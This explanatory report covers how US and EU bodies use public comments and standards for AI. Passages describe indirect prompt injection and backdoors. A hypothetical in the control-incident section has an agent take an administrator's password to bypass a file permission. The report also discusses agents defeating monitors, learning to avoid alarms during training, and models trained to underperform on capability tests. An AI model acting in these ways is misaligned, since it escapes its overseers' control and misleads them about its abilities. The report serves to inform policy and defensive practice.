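Agencies can often spot form letters because the text is nearly identical. The EPA, for example, uses plagiarism software to group them. Language models make this harder because they can produce many comments that make a similar point in different words. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to send close to 1,000 comments to a consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come*.

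AI can also help people who have something to say but can't afford a lawyer, so an agency that rejected every comment written with its help would lose useful ones. It's more practical to ask whether the model adds anything. Spangher and colleagues had five language models write comments on the proposals in 558 rulemakings and compared them with the real ones. The models copied the style well, but only 18% to 30% of their points matched one that a person had made. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since a model's comment could include a point that everyone else had missed.

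The models' comments were also much less critical than people's. For example, only 5.1% of GPT-5 mini's points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of the human ones. For most models, the comments agreed least often with those from labour unions, and prompting the models to write as a union member hardly helped. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so current ones may do better. Spangher and colleagues generated these comments themselves, so their results don't show how many of the comments agencies receive come from AI.

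At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. The British government has built a tool for this, called Consult. In 2025 it tried the tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and said the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had.

In a technical consultation, the most valuable comment may be one that nobody else has made, and it is probably harder for AI tools to find than the main themes. An AI summary that ranked concerns about Dual_EC by how often people raised them might have put the possible backdoor near the bottom. An agency that uses these tools should have its technical staff read at least the substantial comments in full. That would have been practical for the 244 responses on the Cybersecurity Framework, but not for the 22 million the FCC received.

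### Who has to deal with an objection

Under rough consensus, an IETF working group must answer objections, and the person who raised one can reply and point out what the group has misunderstood. In US rulemaking, the agency usually answers comments when it announces the final rule, and anyone who thinks an answer is wrong has to go to court. If an agency asks for comments when it isn't required to, it may not answer them at all.

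Officials have reasons to keep the final decision, since they can end a deadlock between rival companies and act for people who never sent a comment. An agency can keep that power and still publish a reply to each substantive objection, as NIST promised to do for its encryption standards after Dual_EC. If it publishes the replies with a revised draft and allows a second round of comments, people can challenge a bad answer before the text is final.

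## How has the United States used comments and drafts for AI safety?

US agencies have asked the public for comments on AI many times since 2021, but nearly always on voluntary documents or general questions, where the law doesn't require them to respond. Some useful documents have still come out of this, and whether people could see a draft has mattered more than how many commented.

### What the law expects of agencies

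The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act (NTTAA) of 1995 is the basis for the US preference for voluntary consensus standards. It also requires agencies to help write these standards when doing so serves the public interest and fits their duties and budgets. An agency that can't afford to send a specialist to a committee can therefore legally stay away. The Act defines technical standards to include "related management systems practices", so management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 can qualify as well as product specifications.

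So far the Act has had little direct effect on AI safety, because its preference for private standards applies when an agency is buying or regulating and a suitable standard exists. Federal agencies have few binding rules on the safety of advanced AI models, and standards bodies have finished few standards for testing them. NIST can still publish its own guidance, because guidance isn't regulation. But OMB's Circular A-119 discourages agencies from competing with standards bodies, which helps explain why NIST presents so much of its AI work as preparation for standards that other organizations will approve.

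### From the risk framework to the AI Action Plan

Congress ordered NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework in a law passed on 1 January 2021. NIST began that July with a request for information. It then published a concept paper and two full drafts, took comments on each, and held three workshops. The drafts drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST issued the final version in January 2023.

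The framework divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions. "Govern" means setting out who is responsible for what, "map" means working out where a system will be used and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing for those problems, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. NIST also listed seven qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security and fairness. The first draft sorted these qualities into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles, but NIST replaced the three groups with a single list in the second draft. The framework has no pass marks. For example, an organisation should write down how much risk it will accept, but it chooses the amount.

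Some standards now cite NIST's framework, according to slides NIST presented in March 2026, and NIST has published tables that match its sections to those of other frameworks. The framework is voluntary, but like the Cybersecurity Framework, it has acquired some legal force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence in some AI cases if they substantially comply with NIST's version for generative AI or a similar framework.

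A second set of requests came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. In April 2023 NTIA asked how audits and other checks could show that AI systems are trustworthy, and it received more than 1,400 comments. Its March 2024 report recommended that the government require independent audits and inspections of high-risk systems. NTIA had no power to impose this requirement, and Congress hasn't imposed it.

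In February 2024, NTIA requested comments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It received about 330. In July, NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict such models, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The government has not restricted them since, but this was also the easiest outcome because it required no action.

The biggest response came in 2025, when the Trump administration asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received 10,068 comments by March and published the plan in July without replying to individual comments. The White House had given commenters no draft to compare with the final plan, so nobody could see what had changed. The 400 sets of comments on NIST's framework are much easier to connect with a result because they concerned a text that NIST then revised.

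Of the plan's more than 90 actions, NIST's slides list 31 for the agency to lead and 15 for it to support. One was to revise the risk framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2026 the slides still cited version 1.0 of the framework. But the instruction shows a weakness of guidance that an agency issues under its own authority. A new president can order changes to it, whereas changing an ISO standard takes the agreement of other countries' national bodies.

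### The request on AI agent security

The request for information that NIST's AI testing centre issued in January 2026 is the best recent case to follow from start to finish. The centre asked about dangers that arise because an agent contains an AI model. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection), or someone might have planted a backdoor in the model during training. Even a model that nobody had tampered with might do damage by pursuing its task in a way its owner did not intend.

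NIST left ordinary chatbots and criminals' use of agents for cyberattacks out of its questions. It asked which protections people used and how mature these were, in research and in practice. It also asked whether anyone could reliably undo an agent's unwanted actions, how to limit the places where agents operate, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses. The questions about maturity were sensible, because a list of popular protections might include several that don't work.

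Cybersecurity Dive reported from the docket that more than 930 organisations and individuals replied. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the filings by the Technology Policy Institute think tank, counts "over 80 substantive comments". Both figures could be right if most of the replies were short or repetitive, but the review doesn't define "substantive". The lower figure is probably a better guide to how much technical material NIST had to consider.

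By May NIST had published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage people from using agents, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Publishing the summary went further than NIST had promised, though it is not a reply to the comments.

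According to the Technology Policy Institute, commenters mostly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat, and several argued that developers can't rely on the model to refuse injected instructions. Some cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, were among those who wanted at least one fixed-rule check outside the model. For instance, a payment system could block any transfer above a set amount, even if the agent had been persuaded to make it.

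Many commenters also recommended giving agents the least access they need and running them in isolated environments. They agreed less about how strong the isolation should be. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wanted agents to run in virtual machines, which simulate separate computers. It considered containers, which need fewer computing resources, too weak because they share the core of the host's operating system. Several groups thought monitoring was essential but said that standards for recording what agents do were underdeveloped.

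The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, focused its *NIST RFI Response* on NIST's shortlist of nine questions.

### What commenters wanted from government

Riggs and colleagues list three main roles that commenters saw for government: advising people on how to apply security practices, helping them share information, and promoting standards. NIST already does all three, so the comments supported its existing approach more than they suggested a new one.

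Commenters also made more concrete proposals. Amazon, Microsoft and many others wanted NIST to extend its existing security publications to cover agents instead of starting a new framework. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and others proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software. Banking associations wanted guidance on how agents should transact securely with other parties, and BSA, which represents software companies, wanted research into verifying agents' identities.

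The trade associations also wanted all of this to stay voluntary. TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that early mandates could fix security practices in place before anyone knew which were best. The history of OSI gives this argument some support. But TechNet's members would have to pay for any mandate, and its own example was aviation, where regulators set mandatory safety requirements and leave the design open. That example supports performance standards, but it doesn't show that they should be voluntary. ACT, an association of app developers, said that NIST's guidance could shut out small firms if NIST assumes that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company.

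NIST began acting before most of these comments arrived. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* is dated 17 February 2026, 20 days before the comment deadline. The initiative covers formal standards led by industry, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. The comments could therefore influence how NIST approached standards for agents, but probably not its choice of standards as its main response.

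Under the first part, NIST's staff hold technical meetings and look for gaps in existing standards, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects, including protocols for agents. NIST also took comments until 2 April on a separate paper about agents' identities and permissions. It planned meetings, starting in April, on barriers to using AI in particular industries.

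NIST says the initiative is meant to help people adopt agents with confidence. Developers who want customers have a good reason to stop strangers from hijacking their agents, so commercial interest supports safety in that case. The two may conflict when a protection makes an agent slower or less capable and the person it protects isn't the customer.

### How a zero draft works

NIST is trying another way to use public comments, which is to write the first version of a standard and then give it away. People had told the agency that they needed some AI standards as soon as possible, and also that a much wider range of experts should help to write them. These demands conflict, because bringing in more people usually takes longer. NIST's answer was a pilot project for "zero drafts", which has four steps:

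1. NIST picks a topic and narrows it down.
2. It publishes a concept note or an outline.
3. It publishes a full draft.
4. It submits an advanced version to a standards body through that body's usual procedure.

While drafting, NIST collects views in writing and at listening sessions run by other organisations. It also consults other agencies and its own AI consortium. Someone who can't afford to join a national standards committee can therefore influence the text when it is easiest to change.

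NIST originally offered four topics: documentation of datasets and models, testing and evaluation, technical measures for AI-generated content, and basic terms for the parts of an AI system. The pilot is producing documents on the first two. In March 2026, NIST was still turning its outlines into full text. In May, it gave the testing draft its own task group in the renamed consortium, as ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported. Neither draft seems to have reached a standards body yet.

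It is too early to know whether the process saves time, and NIST, which calls the project a pilot, treats this as an open question. The process adds months of work before the formal procedure starts, so it will be faster overall only if the committee then has less to argue about. The committee can also rewrite the draft completely, and by then the outsiders who commented for free have no influence unless they join a national body. Delegates from other countries may also object to starting from an American text.

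### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The practices are mainly for developers whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision, including unreleased models with some of their safeguards removed.

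The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so break through rules or security measures meant to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but makes it an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk. The National Law Review explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent breaking into another company's computers could be both.

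Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a program. The agent lacks permission to change one file, so it finds an administrator's password and uses it to gain access. That would probably be a control incident. If the agent did this because an attacker had hidden instructions in the program's documentation, which is a form of prompt injection, the agencies would count its behavior as instructed, and the attack would be an ordinary security problem. The October practices therefore focus on a different danger from prompt injection, which worried most people who answered NIST's request in March.

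The ten practices, in outline, are:

1. Limit what agents can reach, and build ways to stop them quickly.
2. Prepare the organisation with drills, outside auditors and risk assessments.
3. Monitor the model, the software around it, the computers and the network.
4. Test the monitors, and stop agents from interfering with them.
5. Preserve the evidence, including the model itself and logs that nobody can quietly alter.
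6. Shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones.
7. Check that containment works before restarting.
8. Tell anyone whose systems an agent compromised.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share details with the public where appropriate.

Many of the detailed steps are based on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. Operators should let agents connect only to approved addresses, and treat an agent's output as a possible attack on whatever is monitoring it. People investigating an incident should verify the key facts, with help from models outside the family that caused it. Before restarting, operators can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

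Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training, because a model learns from how its developers respond. If they simply penalise whatever set off an alarm, the model may learn to avoid the alarm while continuing the behaviour. The agencies recommend recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect, though they don't claim that developers always know how to do this.

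These practices are far more specific than the risk framework, but they still leave the main judgement to the company. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that a company should start or resume a run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The practices set no maximum level of risk, and no agency checks the leaders' decision. Companies must still obey existing laws on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but reporting control incidents and near-misses to NIST's centre and the NSA is voluntary. The NSA's involvement is public this time, unlike much of its work on Dual_EC, but a company that reports a near-miss will still be telling an intelligence agency how its model gets around controls.

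### Who had a say in the practices

NIST's practices for AI incidents draw on a workshop it held in May 2026 and on feedback from members of a consortium task group on monitoring and containing agents, according to ExecutiveGov. ExecutiveGov mentions no public comment period. The practices also draw on NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents and its AI centre's experience of running secure tests.

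The earlier request on agents may have helped too. Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that existing definitions of an incident didn't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it legitimately has. The new definition covers that case. But the White House had already asked NIST, in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, to include AI in its guidance on incident response, so the agency would have needed a definition anyway, and the two companies may only have improved its wording.

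The National Law Review's article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark of reasonable care, as a law firm did for NIST's cybersecurity draft, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Its lead author contributes to a task force in NIST's consortium, so she knows the work well but isn't a disinterested observer. This has happened with older NIST publications. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that federal contractors already have to implement NIST's catalogue of security controls, and suggests that they could also have to implement a draft on AI data centres that was open for comment until 25 September.

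### The draft on measuring uplift

The November 2026 draft on uplift (NIST SP 2400-801) addresses a narrower technical question than the October practices. Unlike them, it went out for public comment.

A model's score on a list of questions can't show how much it would help a person. The model may know a great deal about viruses and still be little help to someone who could find the same facts in a library. Researchers can measure this help, called uplift, directly with an experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups and give everyone the same task, but only one group may use the AI. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average results.

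OpenAI published an early experiment like this in January 2024. It asked 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students about the steps in making a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, those with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models.

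The example shows why shared guidance would help. Somebody has to decide how many participants are enough, whether to test novices or experts, how closely a safe task must resemble the dangerous one, and what size of uplift should cause concern. The last decision isn't purely technical. Two laboratories that make these choices differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Comments from people who have run such experiments should be especially useful, because some practical problems only appear once an experiment is under way.

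### Three names for one centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. In January 2025 it published a second draft of guidelines on how developers should prevent misuse of powerful models. A year later the request on agent security still cited that draft, so NIST had apparently neither finished the guidelines nor withdrawn them.

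In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. FedScoop thought the name signalled a move away from safety, but found the centre's main role largely unchanged. According to SSTI, its duties included developing guidelines on AI security, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, The National (2026) reported, NIST's consortium dropped "safety" from its name, and its new goals included promoting the use of AI.

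The centre continued testing, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what the model can do, not just what it refuses to do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. This work gives NIST evidence for its guidance that it couldn't get from a public request for comments, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

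The latest name, CAISSI, came after the president ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence". Where the law allows, the order also bars agencies from acknowledging the old term. The text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts historical documents, so the AI Risk Management Framework can keep its title.

The order keeps the old legal definition for now, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* adds that the proposal must consider whether the new definition should expand or replace the old one.

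This is awkward for an agency that works on standards, because a standard needs agreed terms from the start. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, and the international committees that NIST's staff sit on write about "artificial intelligence". An American draft will need its terms changed before a committee can use it. A broader legal definition would cause more trouble than the name, because the same practice could then apply to different systems in the United States and abroad.

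### The testing framework the White House kept private

While NIST was collecting comments, the White House wrote a testing framework largely out of public view. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary process for companies to share powerful new models with the government before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the government could have access for up to 30 days. Officials worried that such models could find old, overlooked weaknesses in important software. In April, Anthropic had announced that it would first give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences.

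The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. Reports disagree about how much the companies had seen by then. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't yet seen the details. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, from the Croatian news site tportal, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both could be true if the three companies saw an early version but not the final one. Either way, the public had no chance to comment.

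The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, protection against insiders, and which "trusted partners" besides the government could see a model early. The White House was especially reluctant to reveal how it would decide which models were covered and how it would assess their hacking abilities. Only developers and researchers who needed this information would get it. An official told Axios that a document doesn't have to be public just because it isn't classified.

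On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework, and no release seems to have followed. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026), developers of open-source models had been largely left out of the preview. A company that was left out has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it can't read about, while its larger competitors know the rules.

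### Did secrecy make it faster?

| Text | Time to finish | Who could comment beforehand | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | 18 months from the first request | Anyone | Yes |
| October 2026 incident practices | About five months from the workshop | Workshop participants and a consortium task group | Yes |
| White House testing framework | About two months from the order | Reportedly three large developers | No |

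The White House had a reasonable case for hurrying. New models were arriving every few months, and an 18-month consultation might have produced a process for models that nobody used any more. Skipping public comments on a draft probably saved time, but keeping the finished text private saved almost none, because putting a document on a website takes a day.

The government therefore needs a different justification for secrecy. If developers knew exactly how it measured hacking ability, they could train a model to do badly on those tests and avoid the process. Detailed test methods could also help attackers. These are good reasons to withhold the test questions and perhaps some thresholds, but much weaker reasons to withhold how long a review takes, who sees the model, how the government protects it, and how a company can dispute a result. Outsiders could find mistakes in those parts without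 learning anything dangerous.

The October practices are a useful comparison because they also deal with sensitive security problems and the NSA helped write them. The agencies finished them fairly quickly and published them. The process excluded anyone outside the workshop and the consortium, but critics can at least read the result and press for a better second version.

The gap in published detail may soon matter to auditors. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls, an internal team to check them and an outside auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration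 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is only one page long, so it gives auditors little to check. The October practices could fill some of the gap, and so could a finished zero draft on testing. If each company writes its own minimum standards instead, the auditors could end up approving quite different levels of safety.

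## What happens when EU law leaves the technical detail to standards bodies?

American developers can ignore the October practices on control incidents because no law requires anyone to follow them. The EU, by contrast, began with a law, the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that supply high-risk AI systems and relies on standards bodies to work out what those duties mean in practice. The EU has regulated products such as toys and lifts this way since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, in which legislators write the "essential requirements" and standards bodies supply the details.

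### From legal duty to presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can count as high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect the system against attack. The Act gives few details on how to do any of this.

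Those details come from a process that the European Commission, the EU's executive, described in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings and explain the law, but don't write the text.
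3. The national standards bodies put each draft out for public comment, in a stage known as the enquiry, and then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers the legal requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is cited, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company can prove compliance in another way, but this is riskier and usually more expensive. For biometric systems such as facial recognition, a provider that applies the cited standards in full can also assess its own system instead of paying an independent body to do it.

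A standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. Even then, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What becomes of one requirement

Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the article doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

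JTC 21's draft standard for this article, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), turns it into a procedure. The provider writes down what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It identifies hazards and how they could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It decides whether each risk is acceptable, adds controls where needed, checks that they work, and then evaluates the remaining risks individually and together. Once the system is on sale, the provider keeps collecting information and repeats the analysis.

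Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and tests show that it places older people slightly lower than equally qualified younger ones. Under the draft, the company must record this as a risk, estimate its size and try to reduce it. The company must also use "objective criteria" to decide whether the remaining difference is small enough, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but only as advice.

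So Article 9 leaves the hardest judgement to the standard, and the standard leaves it to the company. JTC 21 has a reasonable defence, because no single threshold would suit both hiring software and a medical device. The procedure is still useful because the company must keep a file of its criteria and evidence, which a regulator can inspect. But two companies could follow the standard fully and accept very different amounts of discrimination.

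The Commission may not cite a standard like this. Under its checklist, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also apply to the product and not to the company's competence, yet the draft has a section on staff competence. That may be hard to avoid, because Article 9 itself requires a management process.

### Why the standards are late

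The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The final text of the Act wasn't published until July 2024, so JTC 21 spent more than a year drafting standards for a law that legislators were still changing. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request. The new deadline was August 2026, according to slides by JTC 21's secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

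In its slides, the secretariat gave three reasons for the delay: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among participants from more than 20 countries took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The workload was also heavy. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) mentions a JTC 21 health and safety paper with tips for experts on managing stress.

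Early drafts also needed a lot of work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against the Commission's checklist. They found problems with the level of detail, each standard's scope, and how the standards fitted together.

JTC 21 couldn't save time on quality management by adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission ruled it unsuitable. The Commission found that the standard had a different purpose from the Act and a fundamentally different idea of "risk". The European draft on risk management, for example, covers risks to people and excludes risks to the organisation.

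In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures to speed up the standards, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the full working groups saw them again for final comments. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without a formal vote if its enquiry had a positive result. JTC 21 would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

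The second measure weakens public comment considerably, because JTC 21 could publish a standard without answering a serious objection. The IETF's rough consensus doesn't allow that. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary and that anyone could still take part in the enquiry. They don't seem to have used it for the first standard, since the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records a formal vote that closed in June 2026.

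### How late standards delayed the law

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed them. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law's stated reasons for the postponement include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

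The postponement may have a permanent effect, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to systems that were on the market before the duties began. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely unless the provider substantially changed it. Under the Omnibus, later copies of the same model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. But systems for public authorities have to comply from 2030.

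This gives companies a reason to launch risky systems early, though AI providers update their products so often that many may lose the exemption. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) instead argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this.

The companies that will have to follow the standards also benefit when the standards are late. Simcoe found that commercial interests slowed the IETF down, and the same may have happened in JTC 21. But nobody seems to have measured the effect there, and the changing law and inexperienced drafters could explain much of the delay.

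### What exists by the end of 2026

JTC 21 has finished one standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives October as the publication date and lists the other requested standards as still in development. The October date might refer to the Commission's citation of the standard, without which EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity.

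JTC 21 has published other documents, including a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so its total output looks more impressive than its progress on the Act.

Two of the main drafts, one on risk management and the other on logging, transparency and human oversight, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date for the second. That would be only six months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite the standard. Companies would then have to change their systems to match. Even a short delay could leave them with legal duties and no cited standard, which the Omnibus was supposed to prevent.

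### Common specifications

As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that are inadequate or do too little to protect fundamental rights. The Commission must first establish that no suitable standard is likely to be ready within a reasonable time.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are slightly harder to depart from, because a company that uses another method has to show that its method is at least as good.

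In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write its own specifications, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if JTC 21's finished standards proved inadequate. It argued that standards bodies are better at capturing the state of the art and reaching agreement. The Commission has some AI expertise, but writing a full set of specifications would take far more work than reviewing other people's drafts.

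This makes the fallback a weak threat. When the standards were late, the Commission proposed postponing the duties. Legislators then cited the lack of common specifications as one reason to agree, even though only the Commission could have written them. The Commission might have done better to prepare a short specification for one or two duties, such as logging, where the technical questions are relatively easy. JTC 21 could have replaced it later.

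### The Code of Practice

The Commission relies on a Code of Practice instead of standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission still hadn't requested any standards for them.

The Commission appointed independent experts, mostly academics, to chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including AI developers, researchers and campaigners. Work began in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and took written comments on each. They issued the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline but less than a year after work began.

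The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act says may pose "systemic risk". Signatories must assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; serious cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. As with the draft standard on risk management, each company defines the level of risk it will accept, though it must explain its choice to the Commission.

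Most leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them.

| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 | The Commission | Independent chairs appointed by the Commission |
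| Presumption of conformity | Yes, once cited | Yes | No |
| Position in late 2026 | One published for high-risk systems | None | In use for general-purpose models |

A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but regulators don't have to presume that it has complied. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes like this one through an implementing act, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited.

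The Code was faster partly because its chairs could settle disputes themselves. They listened to comments and then chose the wording, whereas JTC 21 has to find a text that national bodies across Europe will accept. The Code also covers a handful of developers, while the high-risk standards have to suit thousands of companies and many kinds of product. Anyone could read the Code's drafts for free.

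But this method gives a lot of power to whoever appoints the chairs, and participants have no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants didn't get. The chairs did need to learn about the models from their developers, but the Commission could have reduced the developers' advantage by publishing full records of those workshops.

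### Should a private committee decide questions about rights?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that most of the real rule-making would happen through standardisation. They objected that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, and that the European Parliament can't veto a harmonised standard.

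The Commission's main reply is that it has the final say. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, relying partly on the Commission's control over the process. The Commission accepts that it must monitor the work closely, and had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. But it says it can't interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements. The Commission's control may not help much when a value judgement looks like a technical choice, such as how to measure bias.

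Other laws still apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a company could follow the standards and still lose a discrimination case, although compliance may give it some protection.

The risk management draft partly avoids the objection, because it doesn't set a limit on acceptable harm to people's rights. This isn't much of an improvement, since it leaves the decision to the company selling the system, which has even less standing to make it than a committee does. Legislators who want a particular limit probably have to put it in the law, as Nottingham's advice to settle political questions first suggests.

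### Who sits on the committee

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21. More than half of them came from companies or consultancies, and only about a tenth from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google were represented.

The Commission cites a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness began two months later. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both results could be accurate, since some people the campaigners counted as consultants may have described themselves as independent. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer.

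Outsiders can't check which is right. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and its membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identity or employer without consent, except for information in the official minutes. Simcoe could study companies' influence on the IETF because its mailing lists were public, but nobody could do the same for JTC 21.

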